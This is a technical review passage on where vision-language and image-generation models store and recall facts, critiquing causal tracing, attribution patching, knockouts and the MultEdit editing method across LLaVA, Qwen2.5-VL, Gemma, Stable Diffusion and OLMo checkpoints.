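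The strength of the noise may also have been a problem. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, later added noise to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B and did find a late site, using noise equal to the natural spread of the embeddings. At twice the spread they still got usable output, but at three times or more the calculation no longer returned valid numbers. Meng and colleagues used three times the spread for GPT-2 XL. Basu and colleagues don't state their noise level, but if they kept this standard setting, it could explain why they didn't find even the late site.

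The corrupted run uses the same photograph as the clean run but changes the question. For example, the clean run pairs a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", and the corrupted run replaces "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The model can then answer without the photograph, so the probability of "Seattle" should fall sharply. In another example, with a photograph of Vinson Massif, replacing "This place" with "Paris city" reduced the probability of "Antarctica" from 0.86 to 0.003. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary causal tracing.

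This test can't detect anything that happens at the visual tokens, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. The visual tokens come before the swapped words and can't attend to them, so their states are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing. If LLaVA recognized the Space Needle and recalled its city entirely at the visual tokens, the map would still be blank there. Wei and colleagues had the same problem when they put noise on the relation in GPT models.

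### Three layers apart

For the comparison, LLaVA answered the questions with photographs and LLaMA answered the original text versions. Basu and colleagues report these results for the MLP layers at the constraint:

| | LLaVA-7B, picture and question | LLaMA (Vicuna)-7B, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with a high indirect effect | 1–4 | 4–7 |
| Smallest window that shows the effect | 1 layer | 5 layers |
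| Highest probability after restoring | 0.86 | 0.39 |

Basu and colleagues describe layers 4 to 7 as "middle" layers, but both ranges lie in the first quarter of a 32-layer network. The LLaMA range is lower than the peak in GPT-2 XL, which was about a third of the way up. Results from both models support the broad claim that recall depends on MLP layers at early-to-middle depth. Attention outputs in LLaVA's early layers also had an effect, but it was weaker than the MLP effect when the window was one layer.

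This comparison controls for more than most in this field. Both models have the same architecture and number of layers, and their language weights have a common origin. They are also tested on the same facts with the same basic procedure. A difference between their results therefore can't come from grouped-query attention or depth, which complicated the comparison between GPT and Qwen.

However, the traces used a window of one layer for LLaVA and five for LLaMA, and this difference alone could produce part of the gap. A five-layer window centred on layer 4 restores layers 2 to 6, most of which are also in LLaVA's range. Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J that changing the window size can move a peak. Basu and colleagues also found early sites in LLaVA with a three-layer window, but they don't report a trace with the five-layer window they needed for LLaMA.

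The heights of the two peaks aren't directly comparable either, because they are raw probabilities and the paper doesn't give LLaMA's probability in the clean run. If it was 0.45, a restored probability of 0.39 would be a nearly complete recovery.

It is also unclear how many questions the comparison covers, and the map may show only the Vinson Massif example. LLaVA's highest restored probability, 0.86, equals the clean probability in that example, and an average over many questions would be unlikely to match it so closely. The exact gap of three layers may therefore depend on one question, but the evidence for LLaVA's early site doesn't, because Basu and colleagues report early sites in all three parts of their dataset.

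The two models also differ in training, because LLaVA's developers trained the language model further on images with text. As Venhoff and colleagues point out, it is therefore no longer the original language model. Some of the gap could come from this tuning rather than from the image. Tracing LLaVA on the text versions of the questions would separate the two causes. If the site stayed at layers 1 to 4, the tuning would be the more likely cause, and if it moved to layers 4 to 7, the image would be. Basu and colleagues don't report this test.

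Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, compared pictures and text within a single model, though only by accuracy. They used 925 people, places and other entities that LLaVA-1.5-7B could name from a picture. With the same weights, the model answered 45.3% of questions about these entities correctly when the question gave the name, but only 27.6% when it had to rely on the picture.

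### What the restored layers bring back

More fundamentally, a high effect in layers 1 to 4 may not mean that the fact is stored there. In the corrupted run, the picture of the Space Needle is still there, and the model ignores it only because the question is now about the Taj Mahal. If the output of an early MLP layer at "building" mainly represents the word itself, restoring it gives the later layers the information that the question is about a building in the picture. Those layers can then identify the Space Needle from the picture and retrieve "Seattle" as usual, wherever the model stores that fact.

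On this reading, an inference that Basu and colleagues do not consider, the early site partly undoes the swap. This would explain why a single layer is enough in LLaVA, since the model needs very little information to use the picture again. LLaMA has no picture, so if another name replaces "Space Needle", the restored state must supply the building's identity while the other tokens of the name are still wrong.

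Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this reading in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They removed MLP or attention outputs at the question tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13B, nine consecutive layers at a time, and measured how much the top words decoded from those tokens changed. Starting from the first layer, removing MLP outputs reduced the overlap with the original words by about 90%, compared with about 60% for attention outputs. The questions, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", require looking at a picture rather than recalling a fact. Early MLP layers evidently process the words of a question heavily even when there is no stored fact to retrieve.

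Damaging the picture instead of the words is a better test. Venhoff and colleagues did this with 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly, adding noise to the visual tokens. They did not restore every state individually, but estimated the effect with a faster method called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between a layer's clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in that output:

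attribution = |Σ gradient × (clean output − corrupted output)|, summing over the entries of the output

Both the early and the late site appeared when a related language model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, received the name in text, but only the late site appeared when LLaVA received pictures.

This seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, but the two results are consistent if the early layers mostly process the phrase "this building". Restoring the early states of the words is enough when the words were swapped and the picture left intact, but adds nothing when the noise is on the picture, because the words were never corrupted. If early MLP layers at "building" instead retrieved the city of this particular building, noise on the picture would damage their outputs and restoring them should help. Attribution patching is an approximation and could have missed such an effect, but the result is hard to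 reconcile with the idea that LLaVA looks up most facts about a picture in layers 1 to 4.

Other experiments also suggest that LLaVA recognizes what a picture shows later than that:

- Venhoff and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the object in a picture from the states at the question tokens. Their accuracy was poor in LLaVA's early layers and rose sharply from the middle of the network. They used only about ten training pictures per object, so the classifiers could have missed a faint early signal.
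- Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of one picture, but replaced the states of all the visual tokens at a chosen layer with states from another picture. Up to layer 14, the model always named the subject of the second picture. The answer switched back to the first one around layer 20.
- Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the picture in LLaVA-1.5-13B. This lowered the probability of the answer by about 60% in layers 0 to 4 and by about 21% around layer 10 on four of the six types of question. The early drop came mainly from the rest of the picture, and the later one from the patches showing the objects in question.

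Some early recall is still possible given the last result, because information from the picture clearly reaches the question in the first few layers. But it seems to be mostly general information about the scene. Zhang and colleagues saw the same stages on OK-VQA, one of the sources for VQA-Constraints. They also saw them in the 7B model, though the early drop there was considerably smaller.

Cohen and colleagues' result doesn't rule out early recall either. They acknowledge that the model could begin to recall facts about the first picture and then discard them when different visual information arrives. CLIP may also identify some famous subjects before the language model starts. Two related LLaVA models still named between about a third and a half of the entities they knew when Cohen and colleagues froze the visual states as they entered the first layer.

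A direct test would combine the two approaches by keeping the words "this building", replacing the photograph of the Space Needle with one of the Taj Mahal, and restoring the MLP outputs at "building" from the original run. The model could then answer "Seattle" again only if the restored outputs carried information about the Space Needle itself.

### The last 36 visual tokens

Basu and colleagues also asked how information gets from the picture to the early site. They calculated an attention contribution, the size of what one token adds to another through attention. For token j contributing to token i:

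contribution = ‖ Σₕ Aᵢⱼ hⱼ Vₕ Oₕ ‖, summing over the heads h

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to token j, hⱼ is that token's state, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices. In LLaVA's first attention layer, the visual tokens that contributed most to the constraint were numbers 540 to 576, roughly the last 36. The pattern held in all three parts of the dataset. Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens summarize the relevant content of the picture, but left this for others to test. In a talk on the same work, *Understanding Knowledge Storage and Transfer in Multimodal Language Models* (2024), they attributed the summary to the projection layer. That can't be right, because LLaVA's projection layer converts each vector separately and so can't move information from one patch to another, which only the image encoder could have done.

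A simpler explanation is that the last 36 visual tokens are the closest to the question in the sequence, and LLaMA models encode position in a way that tends to weaken attention over distance. Each row of the grid has 24 patches, so these tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) attributes the preference for late visual tokens to this weakening, and reports that in shallow layers, keeping only the tokens from the centre of the picture gave better results on general benchmarks. *ASAP* (2026) describes the same bias towards the bottom of the picture regardless of what is there. In a car-counting task, a method that kept only the visual tokens with the most attention discarded a distant car.

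Some of these tokens may not show the picture. According to *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B gives inflated attention to padding, the blank area that makes a rectangular photograph square. In a wide photograph with padding above and below, the bottom row and a half would be blank.

A large attention contribution therefore doesn't show that these tokens carry the information needed for the answer. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) even reports that early layers spread their attention fairly evenly over the visual tokens, though that study measured attention weights rather than contributions. A more informative test would be to remove the last 36 tokens and see whether performance drops more than when 36 others are removed.

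### The route to the answer and questions with two constraints

The later part of the process looks more like that of a text-only model. Basu and colleagues found that the constraint's last token contributed most to the end of the question in layers 16 and 17, halfway up the network. The transfer has the same form in GPT-2 XL but happens later, about two thirds of the way up.

The knockouts of Zhang and colleagues show cause and effect, which attention contributions don't. Blocking the last token's attention to the question in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B lowered the probability of the answer by up to about 30% on one type of question. Blocking its attention to the picture had little effect on most types. The picture therefore influences the answer mainly through the words of the question. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the picture with detailed captions and used the text-only Vicuna-13B,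 information from the question again reached the last token in the middle layers. Unlike information from the picture, information from the captions also reached the last token directly in lower layers.

Basu and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that information stored in layers 1 to 4 does not move on until layer 16. The delay is easier to understand if LLaVA uses the layers in between to identify what the picture shows.

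The contributions in layers 16 and 17 were also higher when LLaVA answered correctly. Basu and colleagues used the average of these contributions to predict whether an answer would be right. The average scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating right from wrong answers scores 1. The model's confidence scored 0.76.

Results differed for questions with two constraints, such as the one about Nolan's films in 2006. Basu and colleagues damaged the textual constraint and traced the effect at its tokens. They found an effect only when they used a window of at least six layers, and it extended over early and middle layers, in both MLP and attention outputs. They concluded that satisfying two constraints takes more "parametric memory", meaning knowledge in the model's weights.

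However, the traces differ in the words they target as well as in the number of constraints. The single-constraint traces are at the words that point to the picture, while the multi-constraint traces are at a year or a place name. Restoring "this director" can let the model use an intact picture again, but restoring "2006" can't. The model has to combine the year with the director's identity, which may become available only in the middle layers. The wider window could reflect this extra step rather than more stored knowledge.

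### MultEdit

Basu and colleagues tested their early site with an editing method, MultEdit, which rewrites the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. It uses a key k and an optimized value z, as ROME does, but takes the key at the last token of the visual constraint. With W′ for the original matrix, MultEdit chooses the W that minimizes:

‖Wk − z‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The first term asks the matrix to return the new value, and the second penalizes changes to the weights. The solution can be rearranged into a form that makes the comparison with ROME easier:

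W = W′ + (z − W′k)kᵀ / (λ + kᵀk)

This is again a rank-one change. Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so for a key of length 1 the edit closes 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the gap between the old output and the new one. MultEdit omits the matrix C, which ROME uses to reduce an edit's effect on common keys.

They applied it to about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, and to questions about little-known landmarks:

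| | Wrong answers | Little-known landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer after editing | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| The same, with the question rephrased | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Before editing, the probability averaged 0.07 for the wrong answers. MultEdit outperformed two forms of fine-tuning on all three measures, but Basu and colleagues did not compare it with ROME or MEMIT.

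Edits worked best at layer 2. Edits to middle and later layers were less effective but still had some success, which Basu and colleagues note is similar to what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J. The best editing layer here falls inside the traced range, but successful editing is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Later work has not settled on early layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method restricted to the second half of the network, because earlier tracing of objects in pictures had found the main effects in middle-to-late layers.

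The results also don't establish what MultEdit changed. If the state at "building" in layer 2 contains little about the particular building, the key will be almost the same for any photograph with the same question. Suppose the keys for two photographs have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The formula then gives the second photograph about 89% of the change meant for the first. An edit that makes the model place one house in Portugal might therefore make it place other houses there too.

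The check on unrelated questions would probably miss this, because those questions come from OK-VQA and the film questions and are mostly about other things. Basu and colleagues could run a stricter test with their landmark questions, which include two photographs of different houses, both with the question "In which country is this house located?" Editing the answer for one and then asking about the other would show whether the edit is tied to the particular house or to the words "this house".

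## Other models that read or generate images

LLaVA's early site was about three layers before LLaMA's, but other vision-language models don't show a consistent shift towards earlier layers. Some have no detectable early site when the subject is a picture, while others have one for both pictures and names. Many of the relevant studies also examine where a model processes images, which is a different question from where it recalls facts.

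### BLIP

The first causal tracing of a vision-language model seemed to show the opposite of early recall. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues traced BLIP, which has an image encoder, a question encoder and an answer decoder. Unlike LLaVA's language model, the question encoder has only words in its input sequence, and its layers receive the image encoder's final output through cross-attention. The decoder then produces a one-word answer from the encoded question.

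The test used 200 questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?" The researchers multiplied all 577 of the image's embeddings by random noise, then restored the state of one token at one layer. The question encoder and the decoder each have 12 layers, numbered from 0. In the question encoder, restoring a state had a large effect only at layer 11, but it did so for every token. In the decoder, restoring states at layers 9 to 11 had the largest effect.

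Palit and colleagues suggested that the picture might not affect how the model processes the question until the final layer, or that the final layers might override the earlier ones. BLIP's design makes the second explanation quite likely. The noisy picture stays available through cross-attention, so a clean state restored at layer 5 passes through six more layers that can mix the noise back in, whereas a state restored at layer 11 goes straight to the decoder.

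An animal's colour is visible in the picture, so the model doesn't need a stored fact to answer. The result is therefore not evidence for or against early recall.

### Two routes from the picture to the answer

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studied three tasks that also depend on the image: naming an object, giving its position in the image, and giving its position relative to another object. It tested Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on simple coloured shapes and ordinary photographs.

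Their method resembles the swap used in causal tracing. The model receives the same question about two pictures with different answers, for example a circle in one and a star in the other. While it processes the circle, the experimenter replaces the states of the question tokens, in every layer, with those from the run with the star. If the model now answers "star", it reads the answer from the question tokens. If it still answers "circle", it reads the answer directly from the visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of answers that followed the question tokens was:

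| Task | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position relative to another object | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

For relative positions, replacing states one layer at a time showed the information moving from the visual tokens to the question tokens in intermediate layers, and then to the last token. For naming, replacing the states of the question tokens had no effect at any layer, but these tokens became important when the prompt listed the possible answers.

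InternVL showed the same pattern with somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA, unlike the others, also used the question tokens for the position of a single shape. When Salazar and colleagues used knockouts to stop the question tokens from attending to the picture, LLaVA's accuracy at naming shapes fell by 75.5 percentage points, to the level it reached with no picture, while the other two models lost no accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with LLaVA's patching results, which suggested that it used the direct route for naming, like the other models.

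The study also gives a reason to interpret knockout and noise experiments carefully. Blocking the last token's attention to the picture hardly affected Qwen3-VL, even in the naming task, where the model normally reads the answer from the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with noise and supplied only the question tokens' states from the clean run, the model still named every shape and 82% of the objects in photographs. The question tokens' states therefore contain the object's identity even when the model doesn't normally get it from them.

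An intervention that damages one route can therefore reveal a fallback rather than the mechanism the model usually uses. This weakness affects the knockouts by Zhang and colleagues, which suggested that LLaVA-1.5-13B answers mainly through the words of the question, and experiments that add noise to a picture.

None of these tasks requires the model to recall a fact about the object. But the results suggest that a building's identity could remain at the visual tokens until late in the network. A trace that restores only the words "this building" would then miss the place where the model recognizes it.

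### Important visual tokens outside the object

In text, the last subject token is an obvious place to look for information about the subject. It would be convenient if the visual tokens showing an object were equally good places to look. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this in CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They added noise to the picture, restored one visual token at one layer of the image encoder, and measured how much of the matching score returned. They compared this effect with the token's overlap with a box drawn around the object that the text described:

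overlap = area shared by patch and box / total area covered by patch and box

Across 100 samples, the correlation between effect and overlap was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5, average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. The researchers concluded that the tokens with the strongest effects often lie outside the object.

The overlap score exaggerates this. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. In the paper's example, "the lady with the blue shirt", one token restored 72% of the lost score and had an overlap of 0.049, so it could easily have been on the lady herself. The share of each patch inside the box would be a better measure. But several other important tokens in the example had no overlap, so at least some of the effect does come from outside the box.

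Even those tokens may carry information about the lady, because every patch in CLIP's image encoder can attend to every other patch. After the first few layers, a token from the background can contain information about the whole picture, so a visual token's position doesn't reliably indicate its content.

### Recognizing the subject too late

To name the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands, a model must find "Seattle" before looking up the mayor. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that text-only models do the first step in lower layers and the second in upper ones. Some failures may occur because the model finishes the first step after the layers that contain the fact needed for the second. Back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there, often produced the right answer.

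A question about a photograph creates the same problem. To say which city a photographed Space Needle is in, the model must first recognize the building and then recall its city. If it recognizes the building in the middle layers, the early MLP layers that would normally supply facts about it have already run.

Vision-language models have trouble answering factual questions about a subject shown only in a picture, even when they can recognize it. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, compared questions that named an entity with questions that relied on a picture of it. Seven models averaged 84.70% correct with the name and 42.05% with the picture. The researchers kept only entities that a model could name from the picture, and questions that it answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name. The second filter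 favours questions that give the name, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

In LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, correct answers tended to gain probability earlier than incorrect ones. Answers that gained most of their probability after layers 15 to 25 were often wrong. This correlation fits the idea that the model sometimes runs out of layers before it can work out the answer, but harder questions could produce the same pattern.

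Venhoff and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tested 14 vision-language models, each on 1,000 questions about entities that the model could recognize. They compared the models with their original text-only language models where these existed, and otherwise gave the same model the entity's name. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. They also extended their noise test of LLaVA-1.5-7B to four other models:

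| Model | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture | Early site with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | No |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | Yes |

All five models, or their text-only counterparts, had an early site when given the name. When given a picture instead, the three models whose accuracy fell the most no longer had the early site. Linear classifiers could identify the pictured object from the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma, though they had done poorly on LLaVA's early layers.

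The two additional LLaVA models strengthen the evidence that LLaVA doesn't recall facts early when given pictures. But Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma do have the early site for pictures, so it isn't limited to text. The general design doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA both connect an image encoder to an existing language model. Training is a more likely explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL was trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data and Gemma was trained on pictures and text together from the start. But the models also differ in other ways, and five models are too few to confirm the cause.

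### Supplying the missing outputs

If late recognition keeps the early MLP layers from supplying the facts, inserting those layers' outputs from a text-only model should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it answered incorrectly but its text-only language model answered correctly. They recorded the early MLP outputs at the entity's name in the text-only model and inserted them into LLaVA. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

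That comparison favours the method in two ways. The researchers inserted the outputs at the position they estimated would move LLaVA furthest towards the text-only model's answer, which was correct for all of these questions. They also reported the range of layers that had worked best. Choosing the position and layers on one set of questions and testing them on another would give a fairer estimate.

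The experiment supports the view that LLaVA's early layers lack something that the text-only model's early layers have. But the inserted outputs carry both the entity's identity and facts about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the missing part is recognizing the entity or recalling the facts.

A simpler remedy is to ask the model to describe the picture and identify the entity before answering. Once the model has written "Space Needle", its early layers can process the name as text. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, while its text-only counterpart improved only from 44% to 45%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 28% to 43%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%. The gains fit the late-recognition account, but writing a longer answer also gives the model more computation, which could help for other reasons.

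### Evidence against a simple delay

If delayed recognition were the whole problem, models should have less trouble with entities they recognize early. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two versions of LLaVA-MORE-8B. They froze the visual states from one of the first five layers up to layer 20 and counted an entity as recognized early if the model could still name it.

| Image encoder | Recognized | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture | Gap |
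|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 points |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 points |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 points |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 points |

The gap was slightly larger for entities recognized early. Cohen and colleagues concluded that early recognition doesn't help the model use what it knows, perhaps because the identity still reaches the question tokens only in the middle layers. But as a share of accuracy when the entity was named, the loss was smaller for entities recognized early (41% vs. 44% with CLIP, and 44% vs. 50% with SigLIP). So early recognition may help a little, but far less than expected if the gap were due simply to a delay.

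Back-patching has also had disappointing results on factual questions. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) copied visual states from the upper half of three models into their lower half, so that the early layers could process a picture the model had already recognized. Even with the best of the many layer combinations they tried, accuracy on factual questions rose by only 0.3 percentage points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 2.4 in Pixtral-12B and 1.8 in Gemma-3-12B. On questions about the mood of a scene, it rose by 17.8 points in Pixtral.

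Two of these models may have had little room to improve, since Gemma showed no gap in Venhoff and colleagues' test and Qwen2-VL lost only 4.3 points in Cohen and colleagues'. The LLaVA models had more room, but back-patching corrected only 13% of their wrong answers, fewer than inserting MLP outputs at random positions did. But this wasn't a very good test. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Venhoff and colleagues copied the states into layers 13 to 23, which are above the early site. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they copied them from layers 6 to 16, where recognition may not have been complete.

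Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could account for most of each model's performance, separately for pictures and for text. Across five tasks, including factual recall, the two sets shared an average of 18% of their components. The overlap was 12% at the question tokens, even though the words there were identical. But swapping the question-token components found for pictures with those found for text hardly changed performance. Different components in one model can evidently do the same job, so finding different components for pictures and text doesn't show that the model recalls the facts differently.

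### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

An experiment in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) supports the importance of early MLP layers in Qwen and Gemma, but under unusual conditions. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. The models gave the stored answer more often when they saw a picture. When asked who made a work of art, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stored answer 52% of the time with a picture and 4% with a name.

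The researchers then disabled the MLP layers at the entity's tokens, five layers at a time, and measured the change in:

preference = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer in the prompt)

With pictures, the largest drop in preference for the stored answer came from disabling early layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and layers 9 to 14 in Ministral-3-8B. The paper takes this as evidence that these layers retrieve the stored fact. But the same layers may help the model recognize the picture. A model that no longer recognized the Eiffel Tower would also choose Tokyo, because Tokyo is the only answer in the prompt.

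The early MLP layers mattered much less with names. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer, mostly through the MLP layers. The shift was small with pictures. They concluded that the model normally detects the contradiction early enough to suppress recall when it processes a name, but identifies a picture too late to do so.

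This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma recognize pictures in their earliest layers. Both could be true if these models identify the Eiffel Tower early, but in a form that doesn't yet match the words "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt. That would be enough to recall facts but not to detect a contradiction. Copying later visual states into the first layer brought the models' answers close to those they gave for names, as this explanation would predict.

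### Image generators

Researchers have also applied causal tracing to models that generate images from captions. These studies mostly trace styles and objects rather than fact triples, so a different result in an image generator does not show that the GPT result fails to transfer.

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder, taken from CLIP, converts the caption into vectors. A second network, the UNet, uses them to turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The researchers added noise to words such as "Van Gogh" in the caption, restored one layer at a time, and measured how well the resulting picture matched the original caption.

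In the UNet, the important layers were spread out and differed between kinds of content. For example, the first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token had a strong effect. The module and depth differ from those in GPT, but the token position is the same. This is unsurprising, because the encoder also processes text from left to right.

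In newer generators, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind. They suggest that the state arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder alone. In the UNet, about 5% of SD-XL's layers had an effect, and DeepFloyd had no strong site.

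They therefore tried another test, in which a few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive a different caption from the rest. Suppose three layers receive a caption without the artist's name, while the others receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses the style, those three layers control it. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, small groups at layer 45 controlled style and a group at layer 15 controlled objects. But because the caption enters the UNet only through cross-attention, the test shows where the model takes in the instruction to imitate Van Gogh. The knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like could be elsewhere.

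The researchers also tested captions that come closer to factual recall, such as "The British Monarch", which requires knowledge of whom to draw. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers began at layer 6 for this caption and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". In the other generators, the location depended on the kind of content rather than the particular caption. Many newer image generators replace the UNet with a transformer, so these locations can't simply be carried over to them.

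## Pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models

Qwen, LLaMA and GPT models differ in training as well as design, so training could explain some of the differences in where they recall facts. Researchers can isolate its effect by comparing one model at different stages of training, or several models of the same design that started from different random weights. These comparisons suggest that the broad location of recall is fairly stable, while the attention heads involved change a good deal. The evidence that the location is stable is less direct, because few of the studies traced ordinary recall.

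### Forty snapshots of OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) follows the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. It examines 40 snapshots, taken after 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the final model, trained on 2,731 billion.

The test used 160 facts from ten relations, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is a landmark in the city of". The final model knew all of them well. Accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion training tokens for facts about places and similar categories, and after 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. On average, the subjects and answers in the first group appear about 46 times as often in the training data, which probably explains much of the second group's delay.

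Causal tracing would have taken too much compute to run on every checkpoint, so Hakimi and colleagues used a method called information flow routes. It starts from the state that produces a token and works backwards through the network, keeping only components whose contribution exceeds a threshold. These components form the circuit for that token. The method doesn't alter the network's computation, so it measures how much a component contributes, not whether the answer depends on it.

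They then assigned each head a role based on how often it appeared in these circuits. A general head appeared in more than 10% of the circuits for all tokens in the sentences. An entity head passed this threshold only for subject and answer tokens, a relation-answer head only for the answers of one relation, and an answer-specific head only for the answer to a single fact.

| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
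|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including entity heads | 113 | 423 |

The share of active heads therefore rose from 11% to 41%. To measure whether the same heads kept the same role, Hakimi and colleagues compared each snapshot with the final model:

overlap = heads with the role in both / heads with the role in either

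For answer-specific heads, the overlap was only 0.2 even at the last snapshot. If both models had 99 such heads, they would share 33. Hakimi and colleagues describe this snapshot as the one just before the final model, but OLMo had seen only 31% of its training tokens by then. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that these heads were still changing near the end of training.

The answer-specific role is also unstable because of how it is defined. A head that appears in the answer circuit for only one of the 17 landmark facts, such as the Space Needle's, scores 1/17, or 0.06, and counts as answer-specific. If it also appears in the circuit for the Eiffel Tower, its score rises to 0.12 and it becomes a relation-answer head. Hakimi and colleagues found that 48% of answer-specific heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next, compared with 95% of general heads. Some of that difference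 must come from heads with scores close to the threshold.

The MLP layers seemed steadier. All 32 contributed to the answers throughout, and most had a general role. Many switched to a relation-answer role after about 146 to 167 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but layers from the middle of the network upwards almost never switched.

However, this comparison sets 32 whole MLP layers against 1,024 individual heads. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the ones OLMo uses for the Space Needle could all change while the layer's role stayed the same. The thresholds also differed, at 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for heads. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may make MLP layers look more general than they are. Treating the 32 heads in each layer as one unit would be fairer.

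The study also can't show whether the early site moves during training, because it didn't measure the effect of restoring states at the last subject token. Tracing a few of the same snapshots would help answer that question.

### Llama and Mistral before and after post-training

After pretraining a model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their Instruct versions, which had completed this post-training. They also tested versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each post-trained version started from its base model's weights.

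They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each one was true. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, and measured:

score = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high score means the copied state made the model treat the false statement as true. Averaging the scores over many pairs showed which layers and tokens were important. In both base and post-trained models, the important tokens were the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

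Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps of the base and post-trained Llama models ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998. For Mistral, it was at least 0.97 in all but one comparison. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training doesn't change where models store knowledge.

The exception was a correlation of −0.08 for the fine-tuned Mistral model on negated statements about Spanish words. This model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false. That left little for patching to change, so the map gives no useful information about location.

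Du and colleagues also copied states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and adds new ones. If so, a correction developed on the base model might carry over to its post-trained version, though they did not test any edits.

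### How much the similar maps prove

The correlations are less impressive than they look, partly because of how Du and colleagues prepared the maps. They divided the range from the lowest to the highest average score into 20 equal bins, set scores in the lower ten to 0, and gave those in the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1.

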